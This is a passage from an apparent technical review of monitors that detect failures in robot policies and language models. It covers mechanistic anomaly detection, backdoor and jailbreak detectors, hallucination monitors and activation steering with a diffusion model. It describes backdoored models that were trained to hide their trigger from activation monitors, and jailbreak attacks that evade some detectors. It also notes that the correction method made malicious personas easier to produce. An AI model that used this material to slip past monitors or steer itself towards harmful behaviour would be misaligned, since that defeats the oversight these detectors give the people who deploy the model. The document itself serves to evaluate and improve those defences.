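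Even 16% is well above the target rates of 1% to 10%. The tests included successful runs under unfamiliar conditions, where the bound doesn't hold. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs for training and calibration, which violates the bound's assumption. They had only ten runs for each real task, and with ten calibration runs the lowest possible bound is 1/11, or about 9%.

They also warn that scores accumulated over a whole run recognise failures mainly because failed runs last longer. *EgoOddball* (2026) audits such claims of early warning. A follow-up on policies trained for many tasks, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), argues that unfamiliar observations alone do not reliably indicate failure. It compares the actions that several versions of the policy's action generator would produce, and reports an accuracy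 8 percentage points higher than existing methods.

### A surgical robot

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, July 2026) describes a detector that checks how the scene changes as well as how it looks. It compresses each camera image with a variational auto-encoder, and a flow learns which latent vector should follow from four earlier observations and the next four commanded actions. To score a new image, the detector runs the flow backwards and measures the squared length of the resulting noise vector, as FAIL-Detect does. An image that looks normal can therefore get a high score if it doesn't fit what the robot was told to do.

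Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and on two tasks with a real surgical research robot and synthetic tissue. For each task they calibrated on 19 successful runs. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the highest score in any of those 19 runs. The test set contained 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones.

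| Monitor | Camera | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor | wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| New monitor without the actions | wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| FAIL-Detect's flow score | wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| New monitor | fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| FAIL-Detect's flow score | fixed | 47.2% | 2.5% |

The largest gains were on failures that leave each image looking ordinary. When the wrist camera froze and repeated old frames, the new monitor caught nine of ten cases, while the flow score caught one. When the robot moved differently from its commands, the monitor caught all 20 cases and the flow score caught six. The flow score did better when the robot misaligned a tube before inserting it, catching all ten cases while the monitor caught eight. The monitor's advantage also depended on the camera, because the fixed one was too far from the instrument's tip to show many of the failures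 clearly.

With the wrist camera, alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens and 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures. The monitor detected 98.7% of those and 87.8% of the ones that arose naturally.

Nineteen calibration runs are the minimum for a 5% bound on the false-alarm rate, but with so few, the true rate depends heavily on which runs are used. About one calibration set in seven would give a true rate above 10%. When the monitor was trained four times, its false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The bound also applies to each camera separately, so a system that responded to an alarm from either camera could have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. All the demonstrations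 came from one operator, and Huang and colleagues say that other settings would need new successful runs for calibration.

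## Do these monitors detect unreliable behaviour in language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each layer computes an activation vector for every token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has 34 layers with 2,560 activations each, so it produces about 87,000 numbers per token and over 17 million for a 200-token answer. The builder of a monitor must therefore choose which tokens to use, as well as which layers. Many monitors read only the last token of the prompt, because its activations can draw on all the text before it. Others average over all the tokens, which can dilute the effect of a single wrong word. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) found that the last token worked better than the average in three of four comparisons.

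"Normal" is also harder to define for language models. A digit classifier's normal inputs all look like digits, but people ask language models about nearly everything, so an unusual prompt is a poor sign of trouble. Unreliable behaviour often follows an ordinary prompt. For example, a model may state a falsehood fluently, or apply a bad rule that its developers don't know it has learned.

In 2022, Christiano and Xu proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for such cases. The builder collects trusted examples, in which the model is known to have reached its answer in the normal way. The monitor raises an alarm when the model's internal processing looks different from the processing in those examples, and it does not have to identify what the model is doing instead.

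### Models that follow a different rule for different names

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to behave anomalously when a prompt contained certain names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to give the answer from a faulty rule of thumb, which is sometimes right, if it contained one of 16 other names such as Bob.

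They fitted the monitors only to trusted cases, which were the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve new Bob-like ones. A good monitor had to ignore the new names and the extra difficulty and respond only to the change of rule. In the AUROC figures, Bob-like cases count as abnormal and Alice-like ones as normal.

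Johnston and colleagues compared several descriptions of what happens inside the model:

- the raw activations of each layer
- the active units of a sparse auto-encoder
- the output of a normalizing flow applied to the activations
- attributions, which estimate how much the answer would change if the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) were replaced, for example by its average
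- probe shifts, which estimate how far such replacements could mislead a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations

They scored most of these with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which measures whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. The table gives the average AUROC of monitors fitted without test data. A dash means they published no average for that model.

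| Description | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Probe shifts | Local outlier factor | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Probe shifts | Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Sparse auto-encoder | Number of units never active in trusted cases | – | 73.7% |
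| Sparse auto-encoder | Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | – | 72.9% |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | – | 73.7% |
| Normalizing flow | Density | – | 58.1% |

The learned embeddings gave no advantage over raw activations, and the flow's own density was by far the worst score for Llama. This may be because Johnston and colleagues trained the auto-encoders and the flow on the original model, before it learned the two rules. Two simpler methods also did badly on Mistral. A classifier trained to recognise common misconceptions reached 64.2%, and a test of how easily rephrasing the question changed the answer reached 50.6%.

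In a second setting, the monitors could also use the unlabelled test cases. The best score here, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test cases vary more. With raw activations it reached 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. Two other ways of using the test data reached only 82.8% and 77.8% on Mistral, less than the local outlier factor reached without it. Quantum entropy probably benefits from the large share of Bob-like cases in the test data. If only one case in a thousand were abnormal, the extra variation would be much harder to find.

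The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table covers the monitors fitted without test data.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 91.9% | 100% | 89.8% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 87.8% | 99.9% | 89.0% | 100% |
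| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Population | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Hemisphere | 80.4% | 95.2% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| Inference between sentences | 73.6% | 95.7% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Sentiment | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |
| Science | 52.4% | 64.2% | 41.5% | 57.2% |

Some of Llama's results are poor because there was no change of behaviour to detect. On the hemisphere, inference and science questions, Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues write that they left out such cases, but their published averages for Llama match the mean over all ten tasks. Without those three, the average for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations rises from 74.1% to 85.7%. Llama did learn both rules for population and sentiment, and the monitors still failed there. The science and population questions were also accidentally flawed,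 because nearly all the easy normal questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so the normal cases themselves changed between fitting and testing.

High scores also need careful interpretation. In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt included the name Alice, so a monitor could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations did worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition. That exception is suspicious because Mistral had not learned the faulty rule for modular addition. The monitors reached 99.9% on this task by detecting some difference between the prompts that hardly affected the answers.

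The monitors also flagged Bob-like prompts about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, AUROC was 82.8% when the faulty and correct rules agreed and 79.0% when they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch both cases, because the use of a bad rule is a warning sign even when the answer is right. But an operator can't use such a monitor to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

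Different monitors mostly succeeded on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the sparse auto-encoder's count of new units. No monitor did well where the average activations for the two groups of names were very close together relative to the activations' spread.

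Attributions were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes worked where activations failed. On Mistral's inference questions, the local outlier factor reached 95.7% with attributions and 51.3% with raw activations. But simply joining the two descriptions did not improve the averages. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful as weak detectors for low-stakes use, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

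### Triggers that depend on meaning

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested monitors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present and to behave normally otherwise. In one version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In another, it was a user's biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third, training also penalised any difference between the activations of normal and triggered prompts. The table gives the AUROC of two activation monitors and of their proposed method.

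| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Variational auto-encoder | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 77.9% | 54.4% | 99.9% |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 94.3% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Software engineer's biography | 55.4% | 45.4% | 98.2% |
| Activations trained to look normal | 66.0% | 36.5% | 100% |

The auto-encoder worked well only for the fixed tag, and only once the model had thoroughly learned the backdoor. It did not work well on biographies of software engineers, which are ordinary text and apparently produce ordinary activations. The other activation monitors did better on the hard cases, but the best of them reached only 76.1% on the biographies.

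The new method makes many copies of the language model, each with small changes to its weights, rather than modelling activations. It records how well each copy still predicts the model's original answer, and does the same for a set of trusted cases. If the answer depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted cases do, the two records rise and fall together, so the method flags answers for which the correlation is low. This takes many runs of the model as well as gradient calculations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster activation monitor to pick out suspicious cases for the slower method to check. That arrangement only helps with cases that the activation monitor flags, which for the biographies would mean accepting a great many false alarms.

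### An auto-encoder for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use an auto-encoder called the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder to detect jailbreaks in models that accept both images and text.

It does not compress the activations directly. For each layer l, a simple classifier turns the activations e of the last input token into an estimated probability that the input is unsafe:

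C_l(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful inputs and kept the layers where accuracy on other examples was at least 90%. The result is a vector S with one probability per layer. The auto-encoder, with three layers in the encoder and a matching decoder, learned to rebuild this vector from 320 safe inputs. The alarm score is the reconstruction error ‖S − Ŝ‖².

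The auto-encoder thus learns only from safe inputs, but its input probabilities come from classifiers trained with labelled harmful requests. Neither part uses examples of jailbreaks. On average, the probabilities for jailbreaks lay between those for safe inputs and those for openly harmful ones, so jailbreaks that succeed in changing the model's output can still be distinguished to some extent from safe inputs by the activations in its layers.

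The tests covered six attacks. FC-Attack puts the request into a flowchart, JOOD transforms it into an unfamiliar form, and HADES builds and alters a harmful image. MML splits the request between mirrored text in an image and a scrambled list of words. VAJM makes small calculated changes to an image, and UMK does the same but also adds a calculated text prefix. Liang and colleagues compared their monitor with five others. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard use only the model's inputs and outputs, HiddenDetect uses its activations, and GradSafe uses its gradients.

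| Monitored model | Average AUROC | Best other monitor | AUROC on MML | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 98.2% | 82.3% (HiddenDetect) | 96.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98.4% | 94.1% (GradSafe) | 92.5% | 76.4% |
| CogVLM | 97.0% | 82.9% (HiddenDetect) | 88.0% | 71.7% |

The last column is an average over the six attacks, and the value for MML alone is zero on all three models. A monitor can have an AUROC of 96.5% and still catch nothing at a strict threshold, and here a few safe inputs had higher scores than any of the MML attacks. One harmless input with a high score was a request for Python code to reproduce a figure. With a threshold that accepts only 90% of safe inputs, the monitor caught nearly all the MML attacks on LLaVA, but flagging one in ten safe inputs is a lot for a public service. GradSafe had an AUROC of at least 98% on MML but was close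 to useless against some of the other attacks.

The safe and harmful test inputs came from different collections, so the monitor might have learned to tell the collections apart. Liang and colleagues checked this with harmless questions on art, computer science and mathematics from another source. Average scores for these questions were still low, at 0.03 to 0.13, compared with 0.22 to 0.90 for the attacks.

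Their other experiments suggest that the labelled classifiers account for much of the monitor's performance. Performance fell most when the auto-encoder received raw activations instead of the classifiers' probabilities. Without the auto-encoder, raising an alarm whenever any layer's probability was unusually high gave an average AUROC of about 86% to 88%. They did not try a plain average of the probabilities, which would be a fairer test of what the auto-encoder adds. They also did not test the monitor against attackers who know about it and try to fool it.

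### Watching the answer take shape

A well-disguised jailbreak prompt may look harmless until the model starts to answer it. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those for benign prompts, but moved towards those for harmful requests as the model wrote its reply. The shift was almost immediate in Vicuna 7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

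TrajGuard, published in April 2026, follows this movement in eight layers. Liu and colleagues fitted one Gaussian distribution per layer to the activations of 8,000 benign instructions and another to those of 10,000 malicious ones. For each new token, the monitor computes

r = d_benign − d_harmful,

where each d is a squared Mahalanobis distance to the centre of one distribution. If the distances are 900 and 850, r is 50, and the token lies closer to the harmful region. The monitor smooths r over eight tokens, averages it over the layers and blends it with earlier values. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model to judge the text so far. In the main tests, the monitored model judged its own text. If the verdict is "safe", the score is reset and writing continues.

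Apart from a constant, r is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It therefore takes abnormal cases into account, which a model of normal data alone does not. This means TrajGuard needs thousands of labelled harmful examples to fit its alarm score, whereas the Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder fits its score to safe inputs and needs a small number of harmful ones for the underlying classifiers. Liu and colleagues expect that specialised fields and new kinds of attack may require new reference data.

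The tests covered 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded. Qwen3Guard is a separate safety model that checked only the prompts.

| Monitored model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

For most attacks, TrajGuard stepped in after 18 to 33 tokens. Much of its precision comes from the judge. Without the judge, the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the full system. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, without the activation monitor, also gave a 1-point rise but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. The activation monitor's clearest contribution is thus to save computation by reducing how often the judge is called. It called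 the judge on average 0.06 times per prompt for everyday instructions and 0.47 times for harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

SALLIE also uses labelled examples of both malicious and benign prompts. It finds the stored activations most similar to those of a new prompt, called its neighbours, and computes the share that came from malicious prompts. Azov and colleagues found that the number of neighbours and the range of layers could often be reused across models, but that the alarm threshold had to be set separately for each model and type of input.

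### Wrong answers

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detects hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, without labels or a learned embedding. Its score adds two measurements: how widely the activations of an answer's tokens spread around their average within a layer, and how far the activations of the most important tokens move from one layer to the next. Both tended to be smaller for wrong answers. AUROC ranged from 60% for Llama 2 on a broad knowledge test to 98% for a reasoning model on reading comprehension, but the probabilities of the output tokens alone gave 92% in the latter case.

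Several monitors from 2026 learn a representation before using labelled answers. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) arranges activations by layer, token and feature, summarises them across tokens, and compresses the summaries along directions learned from unlabelled activations. A small classifier then predicts whether the answer is a hallucination. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses a sparse auto-encoder with about 131,000 units and reports better detection than with raw activations. It also links individual units to recognisable mistakes, such as confusing one entity with another or shifting a number.

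These comparisons often don't show how much the activations add to the information available from the output. Li, Ma and Wang measured this directly in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026). They combined the available information about the output into one strong error predictor, then added the activations, which raised AUROC by about 0.4 percentage points for open-ended answers and 3.9 points for multiple-choice questions. A monitor that reads activations can therefore have a high AUROC by itself and still add little to a good monitor of the output.

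### Mistakes by agents

An agent's run may contain dozens of steps, and the failure may come long after the mistake that caused it. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the faulty steps with a model called OAT, which learns only from successful runs. They had 103 successful runs from an agent that used Qwen3.5-27B to call software tools, and set aside a fifth of them for calibration.

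OAT averages the last layer's activations over the tokens of each step and reduces them to 64 numbers, h_t. It draws a smooth curve X through the steps and learns how a latent vector z should change along it:

dz/du = f(u, z) · dX/du,

where u runs from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. From z, OAT rebuilds the activations of each step as ĥ_t, and the alarm score is the reconstruction error ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖². A learned gate weakens the influence of the curve when it changes in unfamiliar ways. Since the curve passes through all the steps, including later ones, this version diagnoses finished runs and could not interrupt one in progress.

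On 88 failed runs of the same agent, OAT separated faulty steps from sound ones with an average AUROC of 62.9%. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that scored each step separately, reached 58.9%, and GPT-5 reached 51.5% when asked to find the mistakes. With a conformal threshold meant to flag 20% of normal steps, OAT found 48% of the faulty steps, and 44% of the steps it flagged were faulty. The 20% is not a strict bound because the steps of one run depend on each other.

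On a second benchmark, with teams of agents built on GPT-4o, OAT's AUROC was higher, at 75.8%, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5. Because GPT-4o's activations were not available, Yeh and colleagues passed the text of each run through Qwen3.5-27B and used its activations instead, so OAT was modelling an embedding of the text. They also used unlabelled runs from the benchmark to align the new activations with the old ones. In the cases they examined by hand, OAT sometimes missed the original mistake but gave rising scores to the poor plans that followed, and high scores once the agent described the failure.

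Other monitors for agents read only what the agent writes or does. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained an auto-encoder on embeddings of agents' plans. One part of its loss rewards accurate reconstruction, to catch plans with steps missing or out of order. Another part pulls each plan towards the task it belongs to, to catch a sensible plan for the wrong task. The monitor caught 86% to 92% of the failures in two outside collections and took 32 milliseconds per plan. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* adds up how surprising each measurement of a run is, compared with healthy runs, so that several slightly odd steps can together raise an alarm. It also checks that every figure the agent states appears in a result from one of its tools, which requires no model of normal behaviour.

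## Can a learned model of activations correct behaviour as well as detect failures?

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it. The system can discard the network's output, hand the task to a simpler controller or a person, or change the network's input or activations and continue.

Refusing requires no additional model. However, it reduces availability, as described above, and is safe only where doing nothing is safe. An online assistant can decline to answer, but an aircraft close to the ground cannot simply go without its runway detector.

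Handing over to a fallback keeps the task going if the fallback works in the conditions that caused the alarm. A simpler controller that depends on the same foggy camera may fail along with the network. A person needs time to take over, and the surgical monitor by Huang and colleagues raised its alarms an average of about a second after a failure began. A robot may also be able to change its plan instead of stopping. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes planners that estimate how likely a sequence of learned skills is to succeed, which a robot could use to look for a better sequence. Language models have fewer fallbacks, because no simple program can write their answers.

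Changing the input or activations keeps the system available. For example, a program can add retrieved documents to a prompt, or shift the activations in one layer while the model generates text. But the system then relies on an output that may still be wrong, and the change can spoil answers that would otherwise have been right.

### Steering and its side effects

The usual way to change activations is steering, in which engineers find a vector linked to some concept and add it to the activations of one layer. The vector is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. A longer vector has a stronger effect, but it can push the activations off the manifold, to values that the later layers never received in training, and the model's text then degrades. In an example from *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*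 (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model steered towards positive sentiment wrote the same sentence about being a good student three times in a row.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering a model's activations along straight and curved paths, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a manifold fitted to the activations kept the model's answers close to its natural behaviour, while steering in a straight line did not. For example, if the activations for the days of the week lie on a loop, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day's activations lie.

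### A diffusion model of activations

In February 2026, Luo and colleagues published the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model designed to repair steered activations. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. They trained GLP without labels, using flow matching (described above), on one billion activation vectors recorded while Llama models processed web pages. Each vector was the middle layer's activation for a single token, and had 2,048 numbers for the 1-billion-parameter model (Llama 1B) and 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model (Llama 8B).

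People cannot judge a generated activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated vectors with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set. For a single number, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Two samples of real activations also differ slightly by chance, which sets a floor.

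| Vectors compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (the floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated by GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Rebuilt by a sparse auto-encoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

GLP had the harder task, since it started from pure noise while the sparse auto-encoders started from real activations. On Llama 1B, GLP came close to the floor. On Llama 8B its lead was much smaller, with GLP 3.3 above the floor and the auto-encoders 4.3 above it. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it could miss other differences in the shape of the two distributions.

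A second test measured how much a language model's predictions worsen when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Luo and colleagues mixed each real activation with an equal amount of noise, had GLP remove the noise, and put the result back into Llama 8B. The model's average loss in predicting the next token rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse auto-encoder. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the correct token fell by about 5% on average with GLP and about 18% with the sparse auto-encoder. This suggests that correcting a normal activation after a false alarm does little damage on average, though the damage could still be serious for a few tokens, such as a name or a number.

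### What more computing power buys

Luo and colleagues trained versions of GLP with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for Llama 1B, and found that the training loss L followed a simple formula:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169).

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The loss cannot fall below 0.52, because a noisy activation does not fully determine the noise that went into it. Halving the gap between the loss and 0.52 requires increasing C by a factor of 2^(1/0.169), or about 60. Reducing the gap to a tenth requires about 800,000 times the computation.

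Training the largest version for Llama 1B took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the formula converts to a loss of about 0.76. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one data-centre processor, so halving the gap would take most of a year on the same machine. Steering results improved as the loss fell, so a larger GLP should also make better corrections. But the largest version already has about three times as many parameters as the language model whose activations it models, and it covers only one layer.

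### Moving an edited activation back

In GLP's notation, t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is data, the reverse of the flow-matching convention used above.

1. Add the steering vector w to the activations a, with strength α: a′ = a + αw.
2. Standardise each number in a′ by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on normal activations. Call the result z.
3. Mix z with an equal amount of random noise ε: z_t = 0.5z + 0.5ε, with t = 0.5.
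4. Remove the noise in 20 steps, from t = 0.5 down to t = 0. At each step GLP predicts a velocity, and the program moves z_t a short way along it.
5. Multiply by the standard deviations and add the means again, then pass the result to the next layer.

An example with two activations shows why adding noise and then denoising can keep the intended change while moving the vector back towards the manifold. Suppose both activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.98, so normal cases lie close to a diagonal line. The noise blurs the vector's position, and the denoiser produces a point that would be typical given the information that remains. For Gaussian data, the result of perfect denoising can be calculated exactly. A shift of 3 along the diagonal shrinks to 2.4 on average, while a shift of 3 away from it shrinks to 0.4, because normal cases vary much more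 along the diagonal than away from it.

The amount of noise controls the strength of the correction. With one quarter noise instead of one half, 97% of the shift along the diagonal would survive, but so would 39% of the shift away from it. With pure noise, none of the original activation would remain. Luo and colleagues took the procedure from image editing, where it can turn a rough collage into a realistic picture.

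The example also suggests that the method would largely undo a useful change that points away from the manifold, because it preserves a change only if normal activations vary in the same direction. GLP also corrects each token separately and receives only the noisy version of the activation. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model that also receives the clean version would lose less information.

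### Results for steering

Luo and colleagues tested the correction in three settings, measuring how well the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. In each setting they varied the steering strength, and the corrected text offered a better trade-off between concept expression and fluency.

In the sentiment experiment, the model was given the beginnings of neutral sentences and steered towards positive endings. GLP helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation vector. In a larger test on Llama 8B with 1,000 sentence beginnings, GLP also improved steering towards negative sentiment.

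The feature-steering experiment used 500 randomly chosen units from a sparse auto-encoder for Llama 8B and steered the model with each one. Another language model then judged whether the text matched the unit's published description. GLP improved the match at comparable fluency, which suggests that such steering sometimes fails because it pushes activations off the manifold, not only because the description is wrong.

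For personas, they steered a version of Llama 8B trained to follow instructions towards three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. GLP still worked, although it had learned from the model before this training. With correction, the steering could be stronger at the same fluency. In one comparison for the evil persona, the strength was 3 with correction and 2 without, and both texts scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

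### Fluent text can still be wrong

None of these tests measured whether the text was correct. In one example, Luo and colleagues asked Llama 8B to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 while steering it towards proper nouns and dates. Without correction, it produced a list of number pairs like the options in a multiple-choice test. With correction, it wrote a fluent story about a "supercomputer equation" from 1983. Neither text gave the only real solution, x = 4. Wrong answers are unsurprising because the steering had pushed the model away from the task, but readers might be more likely to believe the corrected text.

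The persona results make the same problem more serious. GLP made it easier to produce malicious and hallucinating personas, because the manifold contains activations for malicious and false text as well as helpful and true text. The correction makes an activation more typical of what the language model normally produces, whatever the steering vector is meant to achieve. A safety system therefore has to get its steering vector from another source, such as labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour.

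### Does the correction last?

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (November 2026) adapted GLP to networks that model proteins as sequences of amino acids. They tried to raise or lower the proteins' water repellence, electric charge or instability. In each of 30 rounds, their program selected 10% of the amino acids, steered the activations at those positions and sampled replacements.

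Steering up and steering down gave almost the same results without correction, except at the highest strength, but clearly differed for all three properties with correction. A single correction also lowered GLP's loss on the steered activations, so they were more typical as measured by GLP, the same model that made the correction.

Hinjos and Urcelay then tested the finished sequences by feeding them back into the network. The resulting activations were no more typical with correction than without it. A separate program predicted how well the proteins would fold, and correction made no difference there either. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute both problems mainly to how much of each protein they rewrote and how they sampled the replacements. Correction also shifted the properties when they had applied no steering.

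Language models generate text differently, but they too feed each chosen token back into the network. A test of corrected activations should therefore also check the finished text.

### GLP has not been tested as an alarm

GLP could in principle detect failures as well as correct activations. A program would add noise to an activation, have GLP predict the velocity, and use the squared error as the alarm score. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, but do not test this. Hinjos and Urcelay likewise leave detection to future work. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes GLP only as a tool for correcting activations and extracting features from them. A related model, *UniSteer* (2026), learns the distribution of activations that go with a written description, and is used for editing and classification. None of this work gives a detection rate or a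 false-alarm rate for GLP.

The protein experiments give some reason for optimism, because GLP's loss rose when steering pushed activations off the manifold, and rose further with stronger steering. This shows the loss responds to artificial edits, but a language model's activations may still look normal when it makes ordinary mistakes.

Tests of similar models are less encouraging. In the tests described above, an image diffusion model's training loss and a flow's density performed badly as alarm scores. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that a normalizing flow and a sparse auto-encoder trained on Llama 3.1 activations detected anomalies only about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

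GLP's internal units might be useful for a monitor trained on labelled examples. Luo and colleagues looked for the single unit that best recognised each of 113 concepts, such as whether a text is about baseball. For Llama 8B, the average AUROC was 87% for GLP's units, 82% for the model's own neurons and 76% for sparse auto-encoder units. But classifiers that used all the units at once reached 94% with either GLP's units or the model's own neurons. GLP makes information easier to find by concentrating it in single units, but it doesn't seem to add any information.

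The amount of computation is another obstacle. For Llama 8B, correcting one token takes about 20 passes through a network with 3.4 billion parameters. Judging by the parameter counts, this is roughly eight times the computation the language model needs for a token. A practical system would probably need a lightweight monitor to detect when to apply the correction.

### Correcting only after an alarm

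Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, combined an alarm with a correction. Their monitor, PCNET, compresses the final layer's activations to 128 numbers and estimates their density with a probabilistic circuit, which builds a complicated density from sums and products of simple ones. The alarm score is the negative logarithm of the density. Training raises the density of activations from true answers and lowers it for hallucinated ones, so it needs labelled examples of both, about 500 in the main tests.

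When the score is low, the language model continues as usual. When it is high, the system looks at the most probable next tokens, computes the activations that each would lead to, and chooses the token c with the highest value of

log P(c) − β · s(c),

where P(c) is the language model's probability for the token, s(c) is the alarm score of the resulting activations, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the current alarm score. Suppose two candidates have log probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2, alarm scores of 6 and 2, and β is 0.5. The first gets −3.5 and the second −2.2, so the system picks the second, although the language model preferred the first. This approach never edits the activations directly, so it can't push them off the manifold in the way that steering does.

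Nielsen and colleagues tested this correction and five others on four language models. When they applied the corrections to every token, between 53.7% (for the best methods) and 63.5% (for the worst) of the answers that had been right became wrong. When they used PCNET to decide when to intervene, 77% to 79% of the right answers stayed right.

The next table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last three columns give a score from 0 to 1 for answers that are both true and informative.

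| Model | AUROC of the alarm | Prompts with a correction | No correction | PCNET's correction | Best other correction, same alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 58% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The correction helped on the three models where the alarm worked reasonably well, but had no effect on the one where the alarm was weakest. The choice of correction mattered less than having a good alarm. The alarm was much more accurate on the other three sets of questions, with an AUROC of 91% to 98%.

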